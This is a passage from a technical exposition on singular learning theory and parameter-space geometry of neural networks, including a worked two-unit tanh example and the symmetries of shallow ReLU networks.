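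Training can stall at some of these subnetworks. If σ(0) = 0 and the idle units' incoming weights are also zero, every critical point of the smaller network's loss is also a critical point of the larger network's. Shahverdi and colleagues show that such critical points occur for a non-negligible share of datasets, and offer this as a geometric explanation of why trained networks often discard units. The explanation is incomplete because critical points include saddle points. Fukumizu and Amari proved that the corresponding points are always saddles in tanh networks with one hidden layer, so something else, such as gradient noise, would have to hold the weights there.

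Convolutional networks, which apply the same short list of weights (a filter) at every position of the input, behave differently. Shahverdi and colleagues consider networks with one filter per layer, where the activation σ is again a generic polynomial of high degree, with σ(0) = 0. Apart from the zero function, almost every function such a network can compute comes from exactly one choice of weights, the rest come from finitely many, and the derivatives with respect to the weights are always linearly independent.

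The neuromanifold still has singular points, which are self-crossings. For example, take two layers with filters of length two, where the filter (p₁, p₂) computes p₁xᵢ + p₂xᵢ₊₁. The filters (0, p) and (q, 0), applied in that order, compute qσ(pxᵢ₊₁). So do (p, 0) and (0, q), because the shift by one position can happen in either layer. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that all singular functions other than zero come from filters padded with zeros in this way, and that, unlike those of multilayer perceptrons, these subnetworks do not attract critical points. Practical convolutional networks usually have many filters per layer, which can be reordered like hidden units, so the result does not directly apply to them.

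Whether every singular function of a multilayer perceptron comes from a subnetwork remained open until Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*, found counterexamples. The smallest has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units, two outputs and the activation function σ(z) = z². It computes

(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

One network squares x and y, takes the sum and difference, and squares again to output (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². Another computes the same function by squaring x + y and x − y, then taking half the sum and half the difference to get x² + y² and 2xy. Squaring x² + y² gives the first output, and subtracting the square of 2xy from it gives the second, because (x² + y²)² − (2xy)² = (x² − y²)². At x = 1 and y = 2, both networks output 25 and 9.

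No reordering or rescaling relates the two networks, and neither has a redundant unit. Graziani, who allows complex weights, finds a third family and proves that the function is a singular point of the neuromanifold. One cannot detect this from the weights or the derivatives at any one parameter. The construction depends on squares, and Graziani conjectures that such cases disappear when the activation degree is high enough, once trivial layers are removed from the architecture.

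### Agreement on the data only

Restricting the inputs to a bounded interval does not enlarge W₀ for tanh networks, but it can for ReLU networks. Consider the network a ReLU(bx + c) with inputs between −1 and 1 and a true function of zero. The network outputs zero on every allowed input whenever c ≤ −|b|, so W₀ contains a solid region of the three-dimensional parameter space.

K is zero on a solid region but not everywhere, which is impossible for an analytic function, so K is not analytic here. With a = b = 1 and uniformly distributed inputs, K is zero for c ≤ −1 and (1 + c)³/12 for c between −1 and 1, so its third derivative jumps from 0 to ½ at c = −1. Averaging over inputs makes K smoother than ReLU, but not analytic. Unbounded inputs do not make K analytic in general either. If the model is ReLU(bx) and the true function is zero, the second derivative of K jumps at b = 0 unless positive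 and negative inputs contribute equally to E[x²]. Watanabe's theorems assume analyticity, so they do not apply directly to ReLU networks. In the uniform-input example, W₀ is still a simple shape, but describing it takes inequalities as well as equations.

A finite sample creates flat directions even for tanh. If a tanh(bx) is fitted to the single data point x = 1, y = 1, the solutions form the curve a = 1/tanh(b). At x = 2, the solution with b = 1 gives 1.27, while the one with b = 3 gives 1.00. The training loss is zero all along the curve, but the function changes, so the flatness does not come from a symmetry.

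This curve also has no singular points. More generally, if a smooth network with d parameters can fit n examples exactly and d is larger than n, the exact solutions form a smooth manifold of dimension d − n for almost all target outputs. Singular points occur only for special targets, such as y = 0 in this example. Changing the data point to x = 1, y = 0 gives a tanh(b) = 0, whose solutions form the cross again.

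Networks at different points of such a manifold can behave very differently away from the data. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the activation functions are analytic and the manifold is connected, the parameters on it that satisfy an additional exact constraint on the network's output form a subset of measure zero.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list internal structures that produce flat directions on a particular dataset. They compare a network's outputs with those of the original trained network, not with the correct answers, so a direction counts as flat only if it preserves the outputs on every example. They identify three sources:

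- **Linearly dependent activations.** If one unit's output equals the sum of two others on all the data, each unit in the next layer can shift weight among the three without any effect.
- **Linearly dependent gradients.** If the outputs respond to changes in a layer's units in only a few independent ways, some weight changes have no first-order effect. Higher-order effects may remain, so these directions are not always exactly flat.
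- **Synchronized ReLU units.** Units that are active on exactly the same examples act together like a linear layer, and their weights can mix. A block of three such units generally has nine free directions, compared with three from rescaling each unit separately.

New inputs can break all of these coincidences, so they are not symmetries of the function. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect them to hold exactly in real networks, and propose measuring flatness at a chosen error tolerance. Exact singular points may then matter less than the broader shape of the low-loss region. The forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues that this is usually true of the learning coefficients researchers estimate from trained networks. According to the post, the only exceptions are some highly symmetric linear and shallow quadratic models, and models with around 20 parameters, where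 the estimates mainly reflect the geometry of a singularity.

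## A worked example with two tanh units and a one-unit truth

The crossing branches of W₀ are easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Take the model

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

which has two hidden units and no biases, and let the true function be tanh(x). One unit is enough to represent it, so the model has a unit to spare. A parameter is a point (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) in four-dimensional space. If the inputs fill some bounded interval, W₀ contains exactly the parameters whose function is tanh(x) everywhere. It consists of 12 straight lines.

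### Solving for the optimal weights

The functions tanh(bx) with different positive values of b are linearly independent. Setting f(x) = tanh(x) therefore leaves three possibilities.

In the first case, b₁ and b₂ are non-zero and differ in absolute value. The two units cannot combine, so one of them must produce tanh(x) alone. Its outgoing and incoming weights are both 1 or both −1. The other unit must have outgoing weight zero, which leaves its incoming weight free.

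If one incoming weight is zero, that unit outputs tanh(0) = 0 whatever its outgoing weight. The other unit again does all the work.

If b₁ and b₂ are non-zero and equal in absolute value, both units compute multiples of the same function. That function has to be tanh(x), so b₁ and b₂ are each 1 or −1, and a₁ and a₂ can take any values that satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1.

| Family | Number of lines | Coordinates (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) |
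|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | 4 | (s, s, 0, t) and (0, t, s, s) |
| Zero incoming weight | 4 | (s, s, t, 0) and (t, 0, s, s) |
| Shared output | 4 | (s₁t, s₁, s₂(1 − t), s₂) |

Each of s, s₁ and s₂ is 1 or −1, and t is any real number. For example, (0.3, 1, 0.7, 1) and (0.3, 1, −0.7, −1) lie on different shared-output lines.

Power series give the same answer without the independence lemma. Washino and Takahashi, in *On the Proof of Lemmata in the Statistical Model*, use them to describe the true parameter set of a two-unit network by finitely many polynomial equations. In this example, matching the coefficients of x, x³ and x⁵ gives

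a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ = 1, a₁b₁⁵ + a₂b₂⁵ = 1.

Let A = a₁b₁(b₁² − 1) and B = a₂b₂(b₂² − 1). Subtracting each equation from the next gives A + B = 0 and b₁²A + b₂²B = 0, so A(b₁² − b₂²) = 0. If b₁² ≠ b₂², then A = 0 and therefore B = 0. If b₁² = b₂², the first two equations give b₁² = b₂² = 1, so A and B are again zero. Each unit therefore has either a zero weight or an incoming weight of ±1, and by the first equation the two units cannot both have a zero weight. The solutions are the 12 lines, and the higher coefficients add no conditions.

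Most of these lines exist because tanh is odd. For activation functions without special relations, the formula of Şimşek and colleagues gives only three pieces when a one-unit network expands to two units. In two of them, one unit has outgoing weight zero, and in the third, the units share the output. Sign flips turn the first two pieces into four lines and the third into another four. The lines with zero incoming weight exist because tanh(0) = 0.

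### Twelve crossings and a loop

Two lines cross wherever their coordinates agree. This happens at 12 points, with exactly two lines at each:

- At the four points (s, s, 0, 0) and (0, 0, s, s), a zero-outgoing line meets a zero-incoming line. The idle unit has both weights zero.
- At the eight points (s₁, s₁, 0, s₂) and (0, s₁, s₂, s₂), a zero-outgoing line meets a shared-output line. The idle unit has the same incoming weight as the working unit, up to sign.

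Each zero-outgoing line has three crossings, at t = −1, 0 and 1. A shared-output line has two, at t = 0 and t = 1, and a zero-incoming line has one, at t = 0. The lines cross at right angles. W₀ is smooth away from the crossings.

Eight of the lines form a closed loop with the following corners.

| Corner | Move to the next corner |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Transfer the output to unit 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | Take b₁ from 1 to −1 |
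| (0, −1, 1, 1) | Transfer the output to unit 1 |
| (−1, −1, 0, 1) | Take b₂ from 1 to −1 |
| (−1, −1, 0, −1) | Transfer the output to unit 2 |
| (0, −1, −1, −1) | Take b₁ from −1 to 1 |
| (0, 1, −1, −1) | Transfer the output to unit 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, −1) | Take b₂ from −1 to 1, back to the start |

The network computes tanh(x) at every point of this route. The output moves from one unit to the other along sides of length √2, which alternate with sides of length 2, where the idle unit's incoming weight changes sign. At the middle of each longer side the idle unit is blank, and a zero-incoming line crosses the loop. Every line therefore connects to the loop, so W₀ is connected, as follows from the general theorem for reducible parameters. Farrugia-Roberts's three-segment manoeuvre for moving a unit into a blank slot follows this loop from the middle of one longer side to the middle of the next.

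Without sign flips, the three pieces in Şimşek and colleagues' count would form an H instead of a loop, with two lines where one unit has zero outgoing weight, joined by a line where both units share the output.

The eight combinations of exchanges and flips act on the loop as the symmetries of a square act on its outline, with the loop's four longer sides corresponding to the square's corners. For example, replacing (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) by (−a₂, −b₂, a₁, b₁) moves every corner of the loop two places along, which is a quarter-turn. Flipping unit 1 exchanges the lines (1, 1, 0, t) and (−1, −1, 0, t), but it maps the line (0, t, 1, 1) to itself with its direction reversed. For any two lines in the same family, some combination takes one to the other, but no combination takes a line into a different family.

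The points of W₀ that a symmetry fixes only partly overlap with its singular points. Exchanging the units fixes (½, 1, ½, 1), which is the midpoint of a shared-output line and a smooth point of W₀. The corners of the loop are singular because two lines cross there, but no exchange or flip, alone or combined, fixes any of them. The four crossings with a blank unit are both fixed and singular. Looking only for parameters with extra symmetry would therefore miss eight of the twelve singular points.

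### The rank of the Fisher information matrix

The rank of the matrix equals the number of linearly independent functions among the four derivatives

tanh(b₁x), a₁x tanh′(b₁x), tanh(b₂x), a₂x tanh′(b₂x).

These are the derivatives with respect to a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂. Because W₀ contains a line through each of its points, the rank is at most 3. By symmetry, checking one line from each family is enough.

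On the zero-outgoing line (1, 1, 0, t), the derivatives are tanh(x), x tanh′(x), tanh(tx) and 0. The coefficients of x, x³ and x⁵ in the first three form a matrix with determinant

2t(t² − 1)²,

apart from a constant factor. The rank is therefore 3 unless t is 0, 1 or −1, which are the three crossings. At each of these values the third function is zero or a multiple of the first, and the rank falls to 2.

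On the zero-incoming line (1, 1, t, 0), the derivatives are tanh(x), x tanh′(x), 0 and tx. No linear combination of the first two equals x, so the rank is 3 for all non-zero t. At the crossing, where t = 0, the rank is again 2.

This distinction may be hard to detect numerically. The combination 1.5 tanh(x) − 0.5x tanh′(x) stays within 0.0035 of x for |x| ≤ ½. If all inputs lie in that range, a numerical computation that treats very small eigenvalues as zero could easily return rank 2 on a zero-incoming line where the exact rank is 3.

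On the shared-output line (t, 1, 1 − t, 1), the derivatives are tanh(x), tx tanh′(x), tanh(x) and (1 − t)x tanh′(x). All four are multiples of either tanh(x) or x tanh′(x), so the rank is 2 at every point of the line, including the smooth ones.

This is surprising because W₀ accounts for only one flat direction at a smooth point. Three directions lead away from the line, but since the matrix has rank 2, K has a second-order rise in only two of them. Along the third, K must grow more slowly than the square of the distance.

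### The fourth-power direction

To find the third direction, write b₁ = 1 + β₁ and b₂ = 1 + β₂ and expand each unit around tanh(x):

f(x) − tanh(x) = (a₁ + a₂ − 1) tanh(x) + (a₁β₁ + a₂β₂) x tanh′(x) + ½(a₁β₁² + a₂β₂²) x² tanh″(x) + …

At the point (t, 1, 1 − t, 1), the direction

(0, 1 − t, 0, −t)

pushes the incoming weights apart in proportions that make their first-order effects cancel. After a step of size ε, β₁ = (1 − t)ε and β₂ = −tε. The first two brackets are zero, and the third is t(1 − t)ε². The change in the function is therefore about ½t(1 − t)ε²x² tanh″(x), and

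K ≈ ⅛ t²(1 − t)² ε⁴ E[x⁴ tanh″(x)²].

Small adjustments to the other weights cannot remove this fourth-power growth, because to first order they can add only multiples of tanh(x) and x tanh′(x), and x² tanh″(x) is linearly independent of both.

For example, let both outgoing weights be ½ and let the inputs be uniformly distributed between −2 and 2. Incoming weights of 1.1 and 0.9 then give a K of about 0.0000036, and weights of 1.05 and 0.95 give about a sixteenth of that. If both incoming weights are 1.1, K is about 0.00045, more than a hundred times its value at 1.1 and 0.9.

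The same effect occurs outside neural networks. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives an example that amounts to choosing one of two coins at random and tossing it twice. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and the two coins in the model land heads with probabilities ½ + θ and ½ − θ. The chance of two heads is then ¼ + θ², which has no first-order term in θ, and K is about 8θ⁴. In Kurumadani's general formula, such a direction adds ¼ to the learning coefficient, half as much as a regular parameter.

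Fukumizu and Amari found that pushing two copies of a unit apart usually changes the loss at second order. That second-order term depends on the smaller network's remaining error, which is zero here because one unit represents the truth exactly. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) calls it an overlap singularity when units coincide and an elimination singularity when a unit drops out. It discusses a two-unit model from a 2008 paper by Wei and colleagues, in which elimination singularities divide the overlap set into stable and unstable segments. Here, the crossings at t = 0 and t = 1 divide each shared-output line in a similar way, but no segment is unstable because K is never negative and is zero on the whole line.

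Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, analyze a similar example with two exponential units, two inputs and a one-unit truth. The optimal set consists of one line, on which the units share the output, and two planes, on which one unit has outgoing weight zero. With enough training examples, the loss at almost every point of the planes grows quadratically in every direction off the plane. At every point of the line, there is some direction off the line in which the loss does not grow quadratically. Their theorems exclude tanh because it is odd, but the tanh example here follows the same pattern.

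They also show how this affects gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the weights move continuously downhill. Near the planes, the distance to the optimal set shrinks exponentially, but near the line it typically shrinks more slowly. In the tanh example, if the loss is cε⁴, gradient flow reduces ε at a rate of 4cε³, so after a long time τ the remaining distance is about 1/√(8cτ). Halving that distance takes a further 3τ, whereas with a quadratic loss each halving takes the same time.

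Another of their results gives a number of training examples that is enough to separate the correct solutions from nearby networks that fit the data but compute a different function. In their example, this number is four for the planes and five for the line. With only one input, their formula gives three for both kinds of branch. Defining a line in four-dimensional space also takes three independent equations, which matches the three polynomial equations above.

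### Two kinds of crossing

As t approaches 1 on the shared-output line, the factor t²(1 − t)² goes to zero and the fourth-power direction tends to (0, 0, 0, −1). At t = 1, this direction points along the zero-outgoing line, where K is exactly zero.

The determinant 2t(t² − 1)² shows how K behaves near the crossings. At (1, 1, 0, t), giving the idle unit a small outgoing weight α adds α tanh(tx) to the output. Changes to the working unit can cancel any part of this term that is a combination of tanh(x) and x tanh′(x). The remainder is proportional to αt near t = 0 and to α(t − 1)² near t = 1, and K is proportional to the square of the remainder.

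Let β be the change in the idle unit's incoming weight from its value at the crossing. After the best adjustment of the working unit, K grows like α²β² at a crossing where the idle unit is blank, and like α²β⁴ at a corner of the loop. Halving both α and β divides K by about 16 at the first kind of crossing and by about 64 at the second. In both cases W₀ looks like the cross αβ = 0 and the Fisher rank is 2, so the shape of W₀ and the rank do not distinguish the two kinds of crossing.

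*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) analyses the corresponding points in networks with more units and outputs. For a single-output tanh network with one input, the lowest power of β in the change to the function is 1 when the spare units are blank and 2 when they copy a working unit's incoming weight. The two kinds of crossing therefore have different learning coefficients.

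| Type of point | Example | How many | W₀ nearby | Fisher rank | Slowest growth of K away from W₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary point, zero outgoing weight | (1, 1, 0, 3) | 4 lines | One line | 3 | Second power |
| Ordinary point, zero incoming weight | (1, 1, 3, 0) | 4 lines | One line | 3 | Second power |
| Ordinary point, shared output | (0.3, 1, 0.7, 1) | 4 lines | One line | 2 | Fourth power |
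| Crossing, idle unit blank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 points | Two lines | 2 | α²β² |
| Crossing, idle unit matches the working unit | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 8 points | Two lines | 2 | α²β⁴ |

### A truth that needs both units

Now keep the model and change the true function to tanh(x) + tanh(2x). Neither unit is redundant, and W₀ shrinks to the eight isolated points

(s₁, s₁, s₂, 2s₂) and (s₁, 2s₁, s₂, s₂).

Unit exchanges and sign flips relate all of these points. The four derivatives are linearly independent at each point, so the Fisher information matrix has rank 4 and K is bowl-shaped near each point.

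The truth tanh(x) + δ tanh(2x) links the two examples. For every non-zero δ, W₀ has eight isolated points, including (1, 1, δ, 2). As δ goes to zero, they approach eight ordinary points on the zero-outgoing lines, two on each line. The Fisher matrix's diagonal entry for the weaker unit's incoming weight is proportional to δ². At δ = 0.01 it is therefore 10,000 times smaller than at δ = 1, and the expected loss around each point forms a long, shallow valley along the nearby line.

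The 12 lines also remain nearly optimal when δ is small. Every network on them computes tanh(x), which differs from the truth by δ tanh(2x), so K is the same along all 12 lines and less than ½δ². For δ = 0.01, K is less than 0.00005, and only a large dataset could distinguish the eight true parameters from those on the lines.

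## Rescaling and other symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer

When a function needs every hidden unit of a tanh network, only finitely many parameters compute it. In a ReLU network there are always infinitely many. Multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number t, and divide its outgoing weight by t:

(a/t) ReLU(t(b·x + c)) = (a/t) · t ReLU(b·x + c) = a ReLU(b·x + c).

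If a unit with one input computes a ReLU(bx + c) and is written as (a, b, c), then the units (2, 1, −1), (0.5, 4, −4) and (20, 0.1, −0.1) all compute 2 ReLU(x − 1). The rescaling factor t must be positive because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z), so rescaling never changes the sign of a weight. Each of the h units has its own factor, so a typical equivalence class consists of h! separate h-dimensional sheets, one for each order of the units.

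Unlike sign flips, rescaling changes the sum of the squared weights and biases. Among the rescalings of a unit, a² + ‖b‖² + c² is smallest when a² = ‖b‖² + c², so weight decay favours this balance. For example, balancing the unit (a, b, c) = (2, 1, −1) lowers its sum from 6 to about 5.66.

### A valley of equivalent weights

The smallest example is one unit without a bias, f(x) = a ReLU(bx), when the true function is θ ReLU(x) for some θ > 0. Suppose the inputs are scaled so that E[ReLU(x)²] = 1. For positive b the network computes ab ReLU(x), and

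K(a, b) = ½(ab − θ)².

If b is zero or negative, the network outputs zero for all positive x and cannot match the truth. W₀ is therefore the branch of the hyperbola ab = θ on which both weights are positive.

The Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives, has b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − θ in the other two places. On the curve, 2ab − θ equals ab, and the matrix becomes

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
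| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

Its determinant is zero. The direction (a, −b) runs along the curve and has eigenvalue 0, while (b, a) runs across it and has eigenvalue a² + b². The valley has no singular points, and it affects the learning coefficient only by removing one of the two parameters from the count.

The walls of the valley are steeper in some places than in others. With θ = 1, the eigenvalue a² + b² is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute ReLU(x). Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, recall Dinh and colleagues' point that common measures of flatness depend on how the weights represent the function, while generalisation depends only on the function itself. Gradient descent also depends on the representation. A small step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², so two networks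 with the same function and the same loss can learn at very different speeds.

### Why the Fisher information matrix is singular everywhere

Differentiating the rescaled unit with respect to t, at t = 1, gives an identity that holds for every unit at every parameter:

b·∂f/∂b + c ∂f/∂c − a ∂f/∂a = 0.

Where the unit is active, the three derivatives are ax, a and b·x + c, so the left-hand side of the equation is ab·x + ac − a(b·x + c) = 0. Where the unit is inactive, all three derivatives are zero.

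Let v be the direction with entries −a, b and c in this unit's coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The identity implies vᵀI(w)v = 0, so the Fisher information matrix I(w) is singular whenever v ≠ 0. A blank unit has v = 0, but the derivatives with respect to its weights all vanish, so the matrix is still singular. Each unit contributes its own direction, so the matrix of a network with P weights and biases has rank at most P − h. For tanh networks, by contrast, Fukumizu's theorem shows that the matrix is invertible at every irreducible parameter.

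The same identity implies that gradient flow keeps a² − ‖b‖² − c² constant for each unit. Training therefore stays within an invariant set of the kind that *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024) analyses.

### Removing the symmetry

One remedy is to fix the scale of each unit, for instance by requiring ‖b‖² + c² = 1. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) instead rescales every non-zero outgoing weight to 1 or −1 and moves its magnitude into the incoming weights, so (2, 1, −1) becomes (1, 2, −2). With n inputs, h hidden units and one output, either choice reduces the number of free parameters from (n + 2)h + 1 to (n + 1)h + 1. Sorting the units then removes the permutation symmetry.

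Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, avoid choosing a scale. They multiply the weights along each path through the network, so that the factors t and 1/t cancel. In a network with one hidden layer, the path from input j through unit i to the output has the product aᵢbᵢⱼ. A path that begins at the unit's bias has the product aᵢcᵢ, and the output bias d forms a path by itself. The network's output is

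f(x) = d + Σ (aᵢbᵢ·x + aᵢcᵢ), summed over the units active at x.

As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is linear in these products, though not in the weights.

The products alone do not determine the function. The units (2, 1, −1) and (−2, −1, 1) have the same products, 2 and −2, but at x = 3 the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 0. Stock and Gribonval prove that the products and the signs of the weights together determine the parameters up to rescaling, at any depth, if every hidden unit has a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero outgoing weight. The products are redundant, however. A hidden unit with ten inputs, a bias and ten outputs has 110 path products, but only 20 independent quantities after accounting for rescaling.

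### What the folds determine

The poles of a tanh network's function identify its units. A ReLU network's function has no poles, but its kinks identify the units almost as well.

The fold of a unit is the set where b·x + c = 0. It is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane in general. The unit adds ab to the gradient of f on the active side of its fold and nothing on the other side. If no other unit has the same fold, f has a kink all along it. Crossing the fold at a right angle from either side then changes the slope of f in the direction of travel by a‖b‖.

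*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) builds on the standard fact that the kinks of a continuous piecewise linear function determine it up to an added affine function (a linear function plus a constant). If two such functions have identical kinks, their difference has none, so a single affine formula describes that difference everywhere.

If two networks compute the same function, and neither contains a unit with a = 0 or b = 0, or two units with the same fold, then both networks have the same folds and hence the same number of units. Units with matching folds must also have the same value of a‖b‖. The kinks therefore determine each unit up to rescaling, except for which side of its fold it is active on.

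The argument also gives the exact rank of the Fisher information matrix. Any linear combination of the derivatives of f adds some affine function

αᵢ(bᵢ·x + cᵢ) + aᵢ(βᵢ·x + γᵢ)

on the active side of fold i. If the combination is zero on both sides of the fold, this function must be zero, which makes (αᵢ, βᵢ, γᵢ) a multiple of the rescaling direction (−aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ). Under the same assumptions about the units, the rank is therefore exactly P − h, provided that inputs occur on both sides of every fold.

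### Reversing a group of units

Whether a unit can change sides depends on the identity

a ReLU(z) = a ReLU(−z) + az.

Reversing a unit by changing the signs of b and c but not of a loses the affine term a(b·x + c). Reversing a group of units loses the sum of these terms, Σ aᵢ(bᵢ·x + cᵢ). The output bias can compensate for the constant part, Σ aᵢcᵢ, but nothing in the network can compensate for the part that varies with x. A group can therefore be reversed without changing the network's function exactly when its slopes sum to zero, Σ aᵢbᵢ = 0.

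For example, ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) has slopes 1 and −1. The constant is −1 − 1 = −2, so

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 2.

| x | Original units | Reversed units, with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 4 − 2 = 2 |

Neither original unit is active between −1 and 1. Both reversed units are active there, but their slopes cancel, leaving the constant 2, which the output bias removes. No permutation or rescaling relates the two networks, because neither operation changes the output bias.

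Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units, whose incoming weights are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with biases −2, −1 and −1. The outgoing weights are all 1, so the slopes sum to zero, and reversing all three units preserves the function if the output bias changes from −6 to −10. The folds of this network are three lines, and each pair crosses at a different point. The example contradicts a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023), under which such geometric conditions would leave only permutation and rescaling as symmetries.

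Tanh units can always flip their signs, but ReLU units can reverse orientation only in groups whose slopes cancel, and most networks have no such group. Orientation reversal is also a jump between separate sheets of the equivalence class, so it does not lower the rank of the Fisher information matrix, and a search for flat directions will not reveal it.

Finding such a group can be hard. With one input, it means finding some of the numbers a₁b₁, …, aₕbₕ that add up to zero, which is a version of the subset-sum problem. Comparing two given networks is much easier, because we only need to compare their folds, the kinks along them, and the affine formula in one region.

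When the slopes cancel only approximately, reversal changes the function slightly. Raising the first outgoing weight in the example to 1.01 and adjusting the output bias leaves a difference of 0.01x between the two networks. On inputs of moderate size, the two networks compute nearly the same function, even though their parameters are far apart.

### Units without effect and units that share a fold

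The remaining cases involve redundant units or units that share a fold. As in tanh networks, a unit with a = 0 or b = 0 is redundant. A ReLU unit with b = 0 and a zero or negative bias outputs zero, so its outgoing weight can take any value.

Two units that share a fold and are active on the same side can merge, even if their incoming weights differ in size. For example, 2 ReLU(4z) + 3 ReLU(z) = 11 ReLU(z). Any other outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ with 4a₁ + a₂ = 11 give the same function.

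Units that share a fold but are active on opposite sides behave differently. They generally cannot merge, but together they can produce a linear function, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The kinks cancel and the fold disappears from the function. It can then move freely, as in an example from Stock and Gribonval:

x = ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t for every t.

If several hidden units have kinks at the same place and these do not cancel, the network's function also has a kink there. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope −1 to the left of zero, and its slope increases by 2 at zero. With two units, this is the only way to produce |x|, up to permutation and rescaling.

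Opposite pairs can also conceal a redundant unit. Take the three-unit network |x| + ReLU(x − 1). None of its units is constant or has a zero weight, and no two can merge. Yet

|x| + ReLU(x − 1) = 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1,

so two units are enough. For tanh, comparing units pair by pair is a complete test of minimality. For ReLU it is not.

Petzka and colleagues deal with this by splitting each opposite pair into one ReLU unit and a linear function. In the example, |x| becomes 2 ReLU(x) − x. They then combine all the linear parts into a single linear function, which needs at most two units however many pairs there were. In the example it needs none, because reversing ReLU(x − 1) adds x − 1, which cancels the −x and leaves a constant. They prove that, after this reduction, two networks with the same function differ only by permutation, rescaling and reversals, with the linear part adjusted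 for the terms the reversals add.

Ramakrishnan reaches the same classification by subtracting one network from the other, which gives a network with twice as many units that outputs zero. After zero and constant units are removed and units active on the same side of the same fold are merged, a unit alone on its fold would produce a kink, which the zero function cannot have. Any remaining units must therefore form pairs ReLU(zᵢ) − ReLU(−zᵢ) whose linear functions zᵢ add up to a constant. Every equivalence beyond permutation, rescaling and the removal or merging of units thus comes from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

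Ramakrishnan also proves that the parameters with any of these extra equivalences lie in a measure-zero set defined by finitely many polynomial equations. Outside this set, permutation and rescaling generate the whole equivalence class. Both results extend to several outputs, where a group of units can reverse only if its slopes cancel for each output separately.

The results above assume that the two functions agree for every input. On the interval from −1 to 1, |x| also equals 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1, but at x = 3 this second network outputs 5 instead of 3. Stock and Gribonval prove that some bounded set of inputs is enough to identify a parameter exactly when no two units share a fold, no group of slopes sums to zero, and no unit has a zero slope. To tell the parameter apart only from its neighbours, up to rescaling, (n + 1)(h + 1) well-chosen inputs are enough for a network with no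 zero units and no shared folds. This is only n more than the number of independent quantities that remain after rescaling, so the number of inputs cannot be reduced much. The right inputs depend on where the folds are, so someone trying to recover an unknown network would first have to find the folds.

### Counting distinguishable networks

None of the special equivalences extends smoothly to the whole parameter space. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves a ReLU counterpart to the theorem of Chen and colleagues. It covers quasianalytic maps, which are smooth maps completely determined by their Taylor series at any one point. Every such map that preserves the network's function at all parameters is a permutation combined with positive rescalings, whose scale factors may vary with the parameter. The result holds at any depth if every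 hidden layer has at least two units.

The paper uses these two symmetries to bound the number of networks that one can tell apart. Suppose that the inputs are bounded and that no weight or bias exceeds a fixed size. The covering number at resolution ε is the smallest number of networks such that every network of the architecture stays within ε of one of them on all inputs. Laying a fine grid over all P weights and biases gives a bound proportional to ε^(−P). For one hidden layer, the symmetries improve it to

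(C/h!) ε^(−(P−h)),

where C does not depend on ε.

Rescaling lowers the exponent because one can enlarge a unit's incoming weights and bias until one of them reaches the size limit, and that parameter then no longer needs a grid. Permutation gives the factor h!, because grid points that differ only in the order of the units represent the same function. Networks whose activation function has more than one bend, such as the clipped ReLU, generally keep the permutation symmetry but lose the rescaling symmetry, and the paper's upper bound for them has the full exponent P.

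For 128 hidden units, the permutations divide the bound by about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. At ε = 0.01, the smaller exponent multiplies it by a further 10⁻²⁵⁶. Both reductions are very large, but so is the bound itself. With one input, the network has 385 weights and biases, so removing 128 from the exponent reduces it by about a third. With 784 inputs, it has 100,609, and the same 128 make up about 0.13 per cent. In wide, deep networks, both savings are minor corrections.

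The paper also proves a lower bound of the same form for one hidden layer as ε goes to zero. The proof relies on almost every such network being identifiable. So neither the exponent nor the factor h! can be improved, although the constants in the two bounds differ and can depend on the width.

The reduced count also limits estimation accuracy. In regression with n examples and Gaussian noise of variance s², the worst-case mean squared error of any method is at least about s²(P − h)/n when n is large. Least squares comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this bound. For deeper networks, the paper proves the smaller exponent without further assumptions, but its proof that the permutation factor is sharp requires almost all parameters of maximal rank to be identifiable among themselves. The hidden symmetries of deep networks put that assumption in doubt.

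## Extra symmetries of deep ReLU networks

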